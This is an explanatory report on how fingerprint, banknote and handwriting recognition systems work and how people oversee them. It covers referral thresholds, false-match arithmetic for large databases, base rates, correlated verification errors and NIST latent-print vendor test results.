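# The reliability and human oversight of fingerprint, banknote and handwriting recognition systems

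## How the three kinds of system work and where people come in

Fingerprint, banknote and handwriting recognition systems are machines and programs that each perform one narrow task. Police forces use fingerprint systems to search prints against files of known people, and banks use banknote systems to check that notes are genuine. Postal services use handwriting systems to read addresses, and some election offices use them to compare the signature on a ballot envelope with the one on file. Each system takes an image or other physical measurement, reduces it to a short description, compares that description with stored ones and produces a score or a category. Cases that the software cannot settle, or that an institution does not want it to settle, go to a fingerprint examiner, a cashier, a keying operator or an election official.

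### From a latent print to a candidate list

A fingerprint is an impression of the ridged skin on a fingertip. An exemplar is a print that an official takes from a known person, with ink or on a glass scanner. A latent print is one that somebody leaves by chance on a surface. It is usually partial or smudged, and often invisible until a technician brings it out with powder, chemicals or special lighting. An automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) is software that searches a print against a database of exemplars. Many agencies now use the term automated biometric identification system (ABIS) because newer systems also hold face and iris records.

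A fingerprint search starts from a photograph or scan. OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendations for the Use of Automated Biometric Identification Systems (ABIS)* (2026), a proposed standard from the American committees that draft rules for forensic science, recommends that laboratories capture prints at 1,000 pixels per inch, or at 500 if their equipment can't do better, and include a scale in the picture. An examiner then crops the image, adjusts the contrast and suppresses anything behind the ridges, such as a coloured background or another print.

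The comparison uses minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or forks. The handbook chapter *Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS)*, by Moses, Higgins and colleagues, describes a typical program for finding them. The program turns the grey image into black ridges on white and thins each ridge to a line one pixel wide. An ordinary pixel on the line has two neighbours, while a pixel with one marks a ridge ending and a pixel with three marks a fork. The program records the position of each point and the direction of the ridge there. Dirt and creases produce false minutiae, so the program then deletes points that fail simple checks, for example because the ridge leading from them is too short. Another check uses a negative of the image, in which ridges and valleys swap places and every true ending should reappear as a fork. Most programs do not record whether a point is an ending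 or a fork, because slightly more finger pressure can make one look like the other.

The resulting list of points is the template, which may also include the number of ridges between neighbouring minutiae, the centre of the pattern and an estimate of the image's clarity in each area. With latent prints, an examiner often marks or corrects the minutiae by hand. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats fully automatic marking as a variation on the normal procedure that is attractive because marking by hand takes an expert so long.

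Matching is like marking the latent print's minutiae on a clear sheet, laying it over an exemplar, and sliding and turning the sheet until as many points as possible coincide. The program does this arithmetically, thousands of times a second. Two impressions of the same finger never coincide exactly, because skin stretches as it presses on a hard surface, the latent print may show only one side of the fingertip, and the extraction step misses some minutiae and records false ones. The program therefore pairs two points whenever their positions and directions agree within a tolerance. In the simplest scheme, the similarity score is the number of paired minutiae divided by the total number in the area where the prints overlap. More elaborate schemes also account for the size of the overlap, the quality of the image and the small distances that remain between paired points. Vendors keep their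 current methods secret, so outsiders know them mainly by their results.

Sources differ on how much a score means. Moses and colleagues treat it as an indication of the probability that two prints come from the same finger. Thompson, Black and colleagues (2017) take a stricter view in *Latent Fingerprint Examination*, a review for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. They point out that vendors design latent searching to find the most similar exemplars quickly, not to determine whether a particular exemplar came from the same finger or how strong the resemblance is as evidence.

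The stricter view fits the candidate list that an examiner receives, which ranks the most similar exemplars by score. Some exemplar will always be the most similar, even if the person who left the latent print is not in the database. A larger database is more likely to contain a close non-match, a print from a different finger that looks much like the latent print. OSAC warns laboratories about this, especially for latent prints with few usable features. The FBI's fingerprint gallery holds 200 million records, according to Biometric Update's *FBI seeks industry input on biometric algorithms for NGI modernization*.

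Each laboratory chooses how long the list should be. A longer list is more likely to include the right person but takes examiners more time to check. The laboratory can also limit the search to one finger, one pattern type or one region. This saves effort, but a wrong guess about the finger or pattern keeps the right exemplar off the list. Moses and colleagues report that a hit commonly comes only after several attempts, with a different image, a different operator or another agency's database. A search that finds no match is therefore weak evidence that the person is not on file.

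### What the examiner does with the list

Examiners describe their work in four steps: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification (ACE-V). Analysis begins before the search, when the examiner studies the latent print by itself, judges whether it contains enough clear detail to be useful, and decides whether to submit it to AFIS. The examiner starts with the latent print alone because someone who has already seen a promising exemplar may look back at the latent print and see the features they expect.

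In the comparison step, the examiner places the latent print beside a candidate's exemplar and compares the overall flow of the ridges, then the minutiae and the paths of individual ridges, and then fine features such as pores and the shape of ridge edges. The examiner has to interpret any differences, because a twist of the finger can make two prints from the same finger look different, and prints from different fingers can by chance look alike at a quick glance.

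In evaluation, the examiner decides whether to report an identification (the prints share a source), an exclusion (they have different sources) or an inconclusive result (the comparison supports neither). Examiners may also declare a print to be of no value. Thompson and colleagues stress that ACE-V contains no formal rule, such as a minimum number of minutiae, for choosing among these. Examiners judge how rare a set of features is from training and experience, without consulting data on how often the features occur. In practice, they move gradually from comparison to evaluation as they form an opinion. Any threshold in a latent print case therefore depends on the examiner's judgment, and two competent examiners may set it differently.

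In verification, a second examiner checks the first examiner's conclusion. Traditionally, the second examiner knows that conclusion and can read the first examiner's notes, but in blind verification they do not know the conclusion. Many agencies verify only identifications, so a second examiner does not check for wrong exclusions. In a NIST flow chart, cases where the two examiners disagree go to conflict resolution under the organisation's own policy.

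Rejecting a candidate on an AFIS screen may also be a weaker conclusion than a formal exclusion. OSAC notes that examiners may record "No Hit" when an ordinary examination would end in an exclusion, and it asks laboratories to state the difference in their procedures.

### Ten clean prints

When police book a suspect, or an employer requests a background check, an operator records all ten fingers under controlled conditions. If an image is poor, the scanner can alert the operator, who can retake it while the person is still there. A smudged print found on a window frame cannot be retaken in this way. Ten fingers also provide far more detail than a fragment of one.

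The matching principle is the same, but the decision is made differently. If the similarity score is above a high threshold, the software declares that the new prints belong to a person already on file. If the score is below a low threshold, it reports no match, and a technician can review scores in between. Practitioners call a search that runs without human intervention "lights out". In Federal News Network's *Automated fingerprint matching at FBI allows employees to shift to higher-value work*, an FBI official says that the bureau can process up to 95% of its 180,000 daily submissions this way, and that the unit concerned shrank from 400–500 employees to fewer than 100 over a few years.

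According to Biometric Update, the FBI runs an average of 5.2 million fingerprint searches a month and 24,800 latent searches, a ratio of about 210 to one. Nearly all of the bureau's fingerprint searches are therefore the easy kind, so a statement about how well "fingerprint matching" works may have little to do with prints from crime scenes.

Latent fingerprint searches have begun to rely less on examiners. In *Characterization of Latent Print "Lights-Out" Modes for Automated Fingerprint Identification Systems (AFIS)*, Dvornychenko, Meagher and Garris concluded that the searches could not run entirely without people, but thought that they could need much less expert help. Validation studies at the FBI Laboratory, summarised in *Next Generation Identification system*, found that better matching had cut the number of candidates that examiners compare per search. They also found that the best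 sign that the top candidate was the true source was the gap between its score and the runner-up's. If a laboratory releases an automatic latent result before an examiner has seen it, OSAC now says that the result should carry a warning that it is only an investigative lead and is not enough for an arrest, a warrant or a charge.

### A banknote in a sorting machine

A banknote machine has a simpler task, but must do it quickly. Rollers separate the notes and carry them one at a time past a row of sensors. Optical sensors record the printed design in reflected light and sometimes in light shining through the paper. Infrared sensors distinguish inks that look alike to the eye but absorb infrared differently, so part of the design stays dark and part disappears. Magnetic heads detect magnetic particles in inks or threads, ultraviolet lamps show whether the paper and its fibres glow as they should,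 and other sensors measure size and thickness.

The software first identifies the note's denomination, series and orientation, because every later check depends on them. It then compares the readings with stored patterns from genuine notes. These patterns are ranges because genuine notes become limp, faded and dirty with use. Wider ranges let more worn genuine notes through but also make a good forgery more likely to pass. The machine accepts a note whose readings fall within the ranges and returns or holds back any other. Many machines also separately check a genuine note's fitness, which means whether it is clean and whole enough to stay in circulation.

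The European Central Bank's *Procedures for testing banknote handling machine types* separates machines that customers operate from machines that bank staff operate. Both kinds must classify notes without intervention from the operator. Among the customer machines, a cash recycler takes in one person's notes, checks them and pays them out to somebody else, with no cashier involved. It must store the account holder's details with any doubtful note it holds back, so that the bank can trace where the note came from. The procedures exclude simpler devices that flag a suspect note but leave the user to take it out of the pile. They also exclude verification aids, which help a person to see a security feature but leave the decision to that person.

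Banknote systems differ from those for fingerprints and most mail because forgers respond to the machines. A counterfeit with new properties can appear at any time, so the ECB urges manufacturers to keep updating their machines.

### An envelope in an address reader

An address reader photographs the envelope and looks for the delivery address rather than the sender's address, the stamp or an advertisement. It divides the address into lines and words and tries to recognise the characters. Reading handwriting from the strokes alone would be unreliable, so the software also uses the pattern that addresses follow and the postal service's list of real addresses. Once it has a postcode and a house number, only a few street names may be possible, and it can match an illegible name to the one it most resembles.

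Srihari and Setlur describe the American version in *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service*. The machine compares its reading with the service's address database and, if it finds a match, prints a barcode on the envelope that later sorting machines can read. Machines of this kind usually give the best match a confidence score and accept it only if the score is above a threshold. If the machine doesn't accept a match, the system sends the image to an operator at a remote centre, who types in the address. The system then sends the result back to the building where the letter is waiting. Passing a case to a person in this way is called referral.

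Machines also refer letters to people for reasons other than bad handwriting. A letter to "123 Main St." may be perfectly legible and still match both 123 Main St. North and 123 Main St. South, or an insert may have slipped behind the envelope's window. Referral was once the normal outcome. In 1996, when the postal service introduced machines for handwritten addresses, its machine readers resolved 35% of the letters they handled. By 2004 they resolved 90%, and manual keying had fallen from 24 billion pieces a year to 6 billion.

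Reading handwriting is a different task from judging who wrote it. A good program for reading addresses gives the same output when two people write the same address, so it ignores slant, spacing and the shape of a looped "g". Someone comparing signatures relies on those habits much more than on the words. The address program can check its answer against a list of real places. An election official has only a few earlier signatures to compare, and these vary because people sign differently when they are older, ill, in a hurry or writing on a screen. The signature being checked may also be an imitation. Success at reading addresses is therefore almost no evidence of success at comparing signatures, even when both programs are called "handwriting recognition".

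### Three ways to divide the work

In a latent print search, the software produces a list of candidates, which has no effect until an examiner reaches a conclusion. Verification aids for banknotes also leave the final decision to a person. In the print search, however, the software alone determines which exemplars the examiner sees. The examiner can reject a bad candidate on the list but has no chance to consider a good one that the search left out.

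In address readers, by contrast, the software decides the clear cases and refers doubtful ones to a person. A tenprint search with a band of scores for manual review works the same way, as does a signature program that passes close matches and sends the rest to an official. People see only the cases with low scores, so even a skilled keying operator has no chance to catch an error that the software makes with high confidence.

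A cash recycler processes a deposit without human review, and a lights-out tenprint search also runs without it. People may set the threshold, audit a sample or hear a complaint afterwards, but the result takes effect before anyone looks at it. Moses and colleagues mention hand-held scanners that show a police officer a green or red light, depending on whether the print matches a record. The officer decides how to respond but does not judge whether the match is correct.

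Many institutions combine these arrangements. The FBI's system decides 95% of cases alone and refers the rest to people, depending on the score. A system's name rarely indicates which arrangement applies to a given case.

### Two directions of error

All of these systems, and the people who work with them, can accept a false match or fail to accept a true one. These two errors harm different people.

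| Task | Accepting a false match | Failing to accept a true match |
|---|---|---|
| Latent print | An innocent person faces investigation, trial or prison, and the real source stays free | The crime may go unsolved, and a wrongly suspected person may lose evidence that would clear them |
| Ten clean prints | A job applicant or arrested person receives someone else's criminal record | A person with a record passes as new, and the database gains a duplicate identity |
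| Banknote | The bank credits a counterfeit, or a recycler pays it out to the next customer | A depositor with a good note has to wait, try again or argue |
| Address | The letter goes astray, at the expense of sender and addressee | The postal service pays an operator to key the address |
| Signature | A forged ballot counts, or a forged cheque drains an account | A voter may lose a valid vote, or a customer's payment stops |

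The trade-off between refusals and errors is easiest to manage in address reading. Each refusal takes postal staff a few seconds to handle, and the postal service can reduce errors by paying staff to handle more refusals. An election office that raises its threshold puts the burden on voters, some of whom may not learn of the problem in time to correct it. With latent prints, the worst harm falls on someone who had no part in choosing the software, the laboratory or the standard of proof.

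When software searches a database, its miss rate, or false negative identification rate (FNIR), is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return the right person. Its false alarm rate, or false positive identification rate (FPIR), is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a candidate above the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The false alarm rate is a good measure for tenprint searches but a poor one for ordinary latent searches, because a system that always returns its twenty most similar exemplars will return candidates even when the right person is not in the database, and this does harm only if an examiner accepts one of them.

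Examiners therefore need their own terms. A false identification is a conclusion that two prints share a source when they do not, and a false exclusion is a conclusion that they have different sources when they share one. An inconclusive result is neither, but it can mean that a usable print goes unused. How a study counts inconclusive results can also change its reported error rate.

Measuring any of these rates requires ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the system or person under test. Ground truth is seldom available in casework. A laboratory knows how many identifications it has made and how many its second examiners have disputed, but it usually has no separate way to learn who left the print.

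## What probability theory says about thresholds, rare cases and second checks

A laboratory that cannot learn its error rate from casework can still use probability theory to work out what a given error rate would imply. It can calculate the referral threshold that minimizes expected loss, the number of false matches to expect from a large database, the share of alarms that will be false, and the number of errors likely to remain after a second check. These results depend on the error rates used and on assumptions about how errors are related. Those assumptions are often wrong, and sometimes this makes a result wrong by a factor of a hundred.

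### When a case is worth referring

The theory of referral began with reading machines. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, looked for the decision rule with the lowest expected loss for machines reading characters blurred by bad printing or by noise in the machines' own circuits. The result is now known as Chow's rule. Let q be the chance that the machine's best answer is wrong, E the loss from an error and R the loss from a referral. Accepting the answer has an expected loss of q × E and referring it has a loss of R, so referral has the lower expected loss whenever q is greater than R/E.

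Suppose that keying an address by hand costs 5 cents and a misread address costs a dollar. The postal service should then have a person key any address that the machine has more than a 5% chance of misreading. At a 3% chance of error, accepting the machine's reading costs an average of 3 cents per letter, which is less than the cost of keying. At 12%, the average cost is 12 cents, so keying is cheaper.

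Under this rule, the accuracy of the probabilities matters most near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example that treats a referral as a fifth as bad as an error, which puts the threshold at 80% confidence. Whether the true figure for a case is 88% or 96% then makes no difference, because both are above the threshold.

In this simple form, the rule assumes that the person who receives the case makes no errors. If keying operators misread a share h of the letters referred to them, a referral costs R + h × E, and the threshold rises to R/E + h. With a hypothetical 2% keying error rate, the postal service should refer a letter when the probability of a machine error is above 7%, instead of 5%. Here h is the operators' error rate on letters that are hard for the machine to read, which may be much higher than their rate on ordinary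 mail.

Signature checks need two thresholds because the two kinds of error cost different amounts. Suppose that a review by an official costs $2, accepting a forgery costs $200 and refusing a genuine signature costs $50. The program should accept a signature when the chance of forgery is below 1%, refuse it when the chance that it is genuine is below 4%, and refer the rest to an official. These thresholds depend on the price put on a lost vote, which is a political decision.

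Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the error rate can be calculated from how referrals change with the threshold. Suppose a post office lowers its threshold from 6% to 5% and so refers 1,000 more letters. The machine estimated a 5–6% chance of misreading each of those letters, so it should make 50 to 60 fewer errors. If a trial on letters with known addresses finds only ten fewer, the machine's estimates are wrong in that range.

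Such a discrepancy is a failure of calibration. Confidence scores are well calibrated if, for example, 95% of the answers with a score of 95% are correct. Chow's rule needs the true probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says are impossible to know exactly in practice. Suppose a hypothetical address reader estimates a 4% chance of error for a group of letters when the true figure is 10%. It accepts them all, at an expected cost of 10 cents each, when keying would have cost 5 cents each. On a million such letters, the mistake adds $50,000 to the expected cost.

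In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues therefore advise against applying Chow's rule directly to estimated scores. They prefer to choose the threshold from error rates measured on cases with known answers. A related method, which *ShiftGuard* (2026) credits to Geifman and El-Yaniv, chooses a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted cases below a set limit with a stated level of confidence. Both methods need test cases that resemble those the machine will process in use.

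Recalibrating the scores does little to separate wrong answers from right ones. If a reader is right on 95% of letters, a perfect set of scores would rank every wrong answer below every right one, and the post office could remove all the errors by referring the lowest 5%. Real scores rank some wrong answers above right ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, showed that the usual kind of recalibration stretches or compresses the scale but rarely changes the order of the cases. It can help place the threshold better, but some wrong answers will still score higher than many right ones. In their experiments, on artificial data and on standard image and language tests, only methods that used more information about each input improved the order much.

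Using a single threshold also assumes that a score means the same thing for every kind of case. A signature program might be well calibrated for voters with ten signatures on file but overconfident for voters with only one. Separate thresholds can correct this, but each needs test data from its own group, and there is little data for small groups.

The most serious failure involves inputs unlike any the system has processed before. A score that compares known categories may be high only because the other categories fit even worse. The system could therefore label a new type of counterfeit "genuine" with high confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish referral for ambiguity from referral for novelty, which requires a measure of how far an input lies from the training examples. Many common programs have no such measure, and lowering the threshold for referral does not add one.

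### Why a larger database produces more false matches

A referral threshold applies to one answer at a time, but a fingerprint search makes millions of comparisons and each could produce a false match. Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, gives the standard derivation. Let p be the chance that the software wrongly matches two prints from different fingers. The chance that one comparison does not produce a false match is 1 − p. The chance that none of N independent comparisons does so is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is:

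1 − (1 − p)^N

When N × p is small, the chance of at least one false match is close to N × p. Daugman, a Cambridge computer scientist who developed iris recognition, gives the example of a system that wrongly accepts one impostor in 1,000. That may be tolerable for checking one claimed identity, but the chance of a false match rises to 18% when searching a database of 200 people and 86% with 2,000.

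The same arithmetic applies to a far more accurate system. The table uses a hypothetical false match rate of one in ten million and assumes that the right person is not in the database.

| Comparisons per search | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1.6 million | 0.16 | 15% |
| 16 million | 1.6 | 80% |
| 200 million | 20 | Almost certain |

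N is the number of comparisons, which can be larger than the number of people. If a latent print could come from any finger and each record holds ten, a search of 1.6 million people makes 16 million comparisons, and the chance of a false match is 80% instead of 15%. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) starts from an acceptable risk and solves for N to find the largest database that a given false match rate can support. At a false match rate of one in ten million, an agency that will tolerate a 1% chance of a false match per search can make only about 100,000 comparisons per search.

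An agency can reduce p by raising the threshold as its database grows. For iris recognition, a small adjustment is enough and causes few extra misses. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, also by Daugman, reports that tightening the limit on the share of differing bits from 0.33 to 0.31 cuts the odds of a false match from one in 4 million to one in 185 million. He attributes this to the statistical structure of iris codes, which he says other biometrics lack. A fingerprint agency therefore cannot assume that a small adjustment, with few extra misses, will be enough.

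Raising the threshold does not help with most latent searches, where the main problem is close non-matches. *The Theoretical Limits of Biometry* (2023) explains that larger databases contain more of them because the average distance between templates shrinks as templates are added. If, hypothetically, one exemplar in a million from the wrong finger resembled a particular latent print closely enough to mislead an examiner, a database of 100,000 exemplars would have about a 10% chance of containing one. A database of 16 million would contain 16 on average, all likely to appear near the top of the candidate list.

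Examiners who work from such lists therefore see a selection of the most misleading prints in the database. An error rate measured on randomly chosen nonmated pairs would understate the risk of a false identification. In 2004, for example, the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, from a database search. Close non-matches can also push the right exemplar off the list.

The formula's result can be too high or too low. In their standard for testing biometric systems, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2021) accept the formula as an approximation only if test results confirm it, because comparisons that involve the same person may be correlated. False matches may be concentrated in a few searches. For example, the average of 0.16 false matches per search could come from one search in 100 that returns 16, while the other 99 return none. The chance of at least one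 false match would then be 1% rather than the 15% the formula gives, but the examiner who received that list would have the very hard job of ruling out 16 false matches.

Some systems use a fast index to skip most of the database, or adjust each score based on the others, instead of making N separate comparisons. ISO/IEC note that the false alarm rate of such a system may stay constant as the database grows while its miss rate rises, because similar exemplars displace the right one. A stable false alarm rate therefore does not show that the system works well with a larger database.

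### When almost every alarm is false

A banknote machine makes one decision per note, so database size is not a problem, but counterfeits are very rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that one note in 100,000 is counterfeit, and that the machine refuses 99% of counterfeits and 1% of genuine notes. In 10 million notes there are 100 counterfeits, and the machine refuses 99 of them. It also refuses 99,999 of the 9,999,900 genuine notes, so only about one in 1,000 refused notes is counterfeit.

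This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If b is the share of notes that are counterfeit (the base rate), d the detection rate and f the false refusal rate, then the share of refused notes that are counterfeit is:

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

A refused note is about 100 times as likely to be counterfeit as it was before the machine read it, but the probability is still small because it was tiny to begin with. A cashier who accused every customer with a refused note would be wrong 999 times in 1,000.

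Better detection barely changes the share of refused notes that are counterfeit. If the machine caught all 100 counterfeits, the share would still be about one in 1,000. Cutting false refusals from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about one in 100. For half the refused notes to be counterfeit, the machine would have to refuse no more than one genuine note in 100,000. A manufacturer that advertises only 99% detection therefore leaves out the false refusal rate, which determines how much work the machine will create for bank staff. Acceptance, however, is strong evidence that a note is genuine, because only one accepted note in 9.9 million is counterfeit.

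The base rate varies from place to place. If a forger has been spending notes at one shop and one in 100 of its notes is counterfeit, half the notes that the same machine, at the same settings, refuses from that shop's deposit will be counterfeit. The detection rate can change too. It might be the hypothetical 99% for forgeries that the manufacturer has studied and close to zero for a new one. The calculation also leaves out the staff, who may become less attentive when nearly every alarm is false. Only experiments can show whether this happens.

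The same effect occurs in fingerprint searches. In 1,000 hypothetical latent searches, the right person is in the database for 100, and the software finds that person in 90. At the 15% rate for 1.6 million comparisons, about 135 of the other 910 searches return only a false candidate above the threshold. So only 40% of the searches that return any candidate find the right person. With 16 million comparisons the figure falls to 11%, although the software still finds the same 90 people. The probability that a candidate is correct depends on how often the people who leave prints are in the database, which police seldom know.

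### How much a second check adds

Testing the refused notes again can reduce the number of false alarms. If a second machine had the same hypothetical error rates and made its errors independently, it would refuse 98 of the 99 counterfeits and only about 1,000 of the 99,999 genuine notes. About one in 11 of the twice-refused notes would be counterfeit, compared with about one in 1,000 after the first test. The errors are probably not independent, however, because a limp or stained note that fails one machine is likely to fail the next.

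Verification of fingerprint identifications raises the same doubt. Let e be the rate at which a first examiner makes false identifications when comparing prints from different fingers, and m the chance that a second examiner misses such an error. If the two examiners err independently, false identifications get past both at a rate of e × m. With hypothetical values of 0.2% for each, that is 0.002 × 0.002, or 4 per million such comparisons.

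Now suppose that a share s of the first examiner's errors would fool the second examiner as well, perhaps because the exemplar is a very close non-match or the latent print has a misleading distortion. All of those errors pass. The second examiner misses the remaining share, 1 − s, only at the rate m. Errors then pass at a rate of:

e × (s + (1 − s) × m)

If s is 15%, again a hypothetical value, the result is 0.002 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.002), or about 300 per million, which is about 75 times the rate with independent checks. The second examiner is still valuable, catching about 85% of the first examiner's errors, but a laboratory that multiplied the two error rates together would claim that the second examiner catches 99.8%.

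| Arrangement (hypothetical rates) | Errors that pass, per million comparisons |
|---|---|
| One examiner | 2,000 |
| Two examiners, independent errors | 4 |
| Two examiners, 15% of errors shared | 303 |
| The same, with a second examiner ten times as accurate | 300 |
| The same, with a third examiner whom the shared errors also fool | 300 |
| Two examiners, 5% of errors shared | 104 |

Once examiners share some of their errors, reducing the proportion they share makes a difference, but better or additional examiners make almost none. Blind verification can help with errors that spread because the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion. It can't help when the prints themselves are misleading, because two examiners working independently may misread the same smudge in the same way. For those cases a laboratory would need a check that uses different information, such as a better image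 or evidence unrelated to fingerprints.

The value of s has to come from tests that show examiners' actual errors to other examiners. The formula also simplifies by assuming that each error either always fools the second examiner or does so at the ordinary rate m, when in reality some prints are merely more misleading than others. ISO/IEC similarly advise that when people make several attempts at a scanner, testers must measure the error rate of the whole sequence directly, because estimates from single-attempt error rates ignore correlation and are sometimes quite inaccurate.

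A second check can also lose correct answers. In a hypothetical case where two examiners each miss 10% of true matches and their errors are independent, a rule that requires both to agree will miss 19%. Correlated errors reduce this loss, which stays closer to 10% if both examiners fail on the same difficult prints.

### What a test with no errors can establish

Many of these calculations depend on very small error rates, and a test may produce no errors even when the true rate is above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

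Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this bound to surgeons who reported operations without complications, but only for series of more than 30. It also applies to examiners and machines. In a hypothetical test where a laboratory's examiners compared 1,500 nonmated pairs and made no false identifications, their true rate of false identifications could still be as high as 0.2%. If a banknote machine caught all 500 counterfeits in a test deck, it could still miss up to 0.6% of such notes.

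Showing that an error rate is very low requires a very large test. To support a claim that only 4 errors per million pass two examiners, a laboratory would need 750,000 error-free comparisons that both had checked. Supporting a false match rate of one in ten million would take 30 million error-free comparisons between prints from different fingers. If every comparison had to involve two new people, the test would need 60 million volunteers. Comparing everyone in a group of about 7,750 people with everyone else also produces 30 million pairs, but those pairs are not independent because each person appears in thousands of them.

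ISO/IEC warn that the 3/n rule overstates the confidence that a biometric test deserves, because error rates differ between people as well as between attempts. Ten comparisons from each of 100 people provide less evidence than one from each of 1,000. If the errors come mainly from a few people with unusual or worn fingers, a small group of volunteers may include none of them. Similarly, a test deck with 500 copies of one forgery is closer to a single trial than to 500. If the test items are easier than real cases, the bound applies only to the easy items, however large n is.

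The bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. Suppose an address reader has read 30 addresses of a rare type without error. The bound on its error rate is then about 10%. If a postal service used that figure in Chow's rule with a 5% threshold, it would refer every such address, even though the reader may be almost perfect on them. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that this kind of caution can backfire in later calculations and recommends using all the available information about the likely rate.

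*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that pessimism accumulates when several bounds are combined, so the product of two 95% bounds is more cautious than a 95% bound. But multiplying the bounds on e and m assumes that the two examiners' errors are independent. If the examiners share even a few errors, the product may be far too low, however cautious each bound was.

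## Tests of fingerprint search software

Most public evidence on how well software searches latent prints comes from NIST. Vendors send NIST their programs, and NIST runs them on its own computers using latent prints it keeps secret. In the 2026 results, the share of searches that fail to put the right person first ranges from under 2% to over 50%, depending at least as much on the prints as on the vendor.

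NIST ran its first test of latent fingerprint search software in the summer of 2007. A second phase began that December, with larger datasets and images at both 500 and 1,000 pixels per inch, according to NIST's *Latent Fingerprint Technologies 2007 (ELFT 07)* (2020). Two further evaluations, which began in 2009 and 2010, compared searches on the image alone with searches that also used features marked by examiners, to find out when marking by hand was worth the effort. In 2020 NIST relaunched the programme as the Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT), which also covers palm prints.

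### How NIST scores a search

The ELFT database holds the fingerprints of about 1.6 million people who left none of the latent prints used in the test, typically with two impressions of each finger. NIST adds exemplars from the people who did leave them. The program searches each latent print against the whole database and returns a list of 100 people.

NIST scores these searches by rank and by threshold. In scoring by rank, a miss at rank 1 means that the right person is not first on the list, and a miss at rank 100 means that they are not on the list at all. Scoring by rank does not use the similarity scores, so it suits a laboratory where an examiner works through the list whatever the scores are.

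Scoring by threshold suits a system that automatically determines whether to report a candidate. NIST searches the same latent prints against a database without the right people, so every top candidate is wrong. The threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is the score that only 1% of these wrong candidates reach. With the right people back in the database, a search counts as a miss if the right person scores below that threshold. Innovatrics, a Slovak vendor, says NIST prefers this measure because operating costs tend to grow with both kinds of error.

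### One program's results

NIST's *ELFT Report Card innovatrics+0014* (2026), dated 27 July, gives results for an Innovatrics program on four sets of latent prints.

| Latent prints | Number | Missed at rank 1 | Missed at rank 100 | Missed at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI Laboratory casework | 49 | 10.2% | 4.1% | Not reported |
| FBI solved cases | 516 | 1.74% | 1.36% | 3.10% |
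| Defense Department operations | 5,257 | 3.01% | 2.23% | 4.85% |
| Collection exercise | 2,272 | 25.09% | 21.52% | 31.65% |

The solved cases all involve one type of crime, which NIST does not name. The collection-exercise prints come from a fingerprint capture challenge run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. NIST added them in March 2026 and, according to its *New ELFT Dataset* (2026), they had never been released publicly. Three certified examiners assessed each image. The results cover only prints that examiners judged suitable for an automated search, so the high miss rate does not come from prints that a laboratory would have refused to search.

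The 10.2% miss rate for the FBI Laboratory set comes from 5 misses in 49 searches, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 22%. The interval for the solved cases is about 1% to 3%, so the FBI Laboratory prints were probably harder for this program, but the test cannot show how much harder. Only two of the 49 searches still miss when the top two candidates are counted.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat every print as an independent trial. The 516 solved-case prints have only 173 exemplars, and the 2,272 collection-exercise prints have 346, so many of the latent prints must come from the same people. The Defense Department set has about as many exemplars as latent prints and gives the steadiest figures. The Innovatrics program failed to build a template from 12 of that set's 5,289 exemplars. A person without a template is effectively missing from the database,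 which may explain some of the 117 searches that did not return the correct match in the top 100 candidates.

### Comparing vendors

Four other NIST report cards from 2026 give results on the same prints: *ELFT Report Card roc+0018* for the vendor ROC, *ELFT Report Card idemia+0008* for the French company IDEMIA, *ELFT Report Card nec+0016* for NEC of Japan, and *ELFT Report Card papil111+0010* for an entrant identified as papil111.

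| Vendor and month of card | Solved cases, rank 1 | Defense, rank 1 | Defense, 1% false alarms | Collection exercise, rank 1 | Collection exercise, rank 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovatrics, July | 1.7% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 25.1% | 21.5% |
| ROC, July | 1.9% | 3.3% | 7.5% | 33.7% | 28.3% |
| IDEMIA, May | 4.1% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| NEC, April | 8.5% | 7.8% | 19.6% | 45.7% | 37.5% |
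| papil111, May | 14.2% | 9.1% | 28.2% | 51.5% | 41.9% |

The weakest program on the solved cases misses 14% at rank 1, while the strongest program on the collection exercise misses 25%. If a buyer compared one vendor's figure for solved cases with another's for the collection exercise, the difference would reflect the prints rather than the programs.

The order of the vendors also depends on the measure and the set of prints. ROC misses fewer Defense Department prints than IDEMIA at rank 1, but more when the false alarm rate is set at 1%. On the collection-exercise prints, IDEMIA does better than ROC at rank 1. For prints like the Defense Department's, an agency whose examiners review every candidate list might therefore prefer ROC, while one that wants automatic decisions might prefer IDEMIA.

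### How much a longer list helps

When the right person is not first on the list, an examiner can read further down. This can help only a little on the solved cases, where the Innovatrics program misses just nine at rank 1. The collection exercise has far more misses, but lengthening the list from 1 candidate to 100 only reduces them from 570 to 489, which still leaves out more than a fifth of the right people.

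The 81 extra finds require a lot of work from examiners. Even if examiners stop as soon as they reach the right person, they must check another 99 candidates in each of the 489 searches that still fail. That is about 48,000 comparisons, or 600 for each additional person found. The first ten places account for 49 of the 81 finds, and the next ninety places for the other 32.

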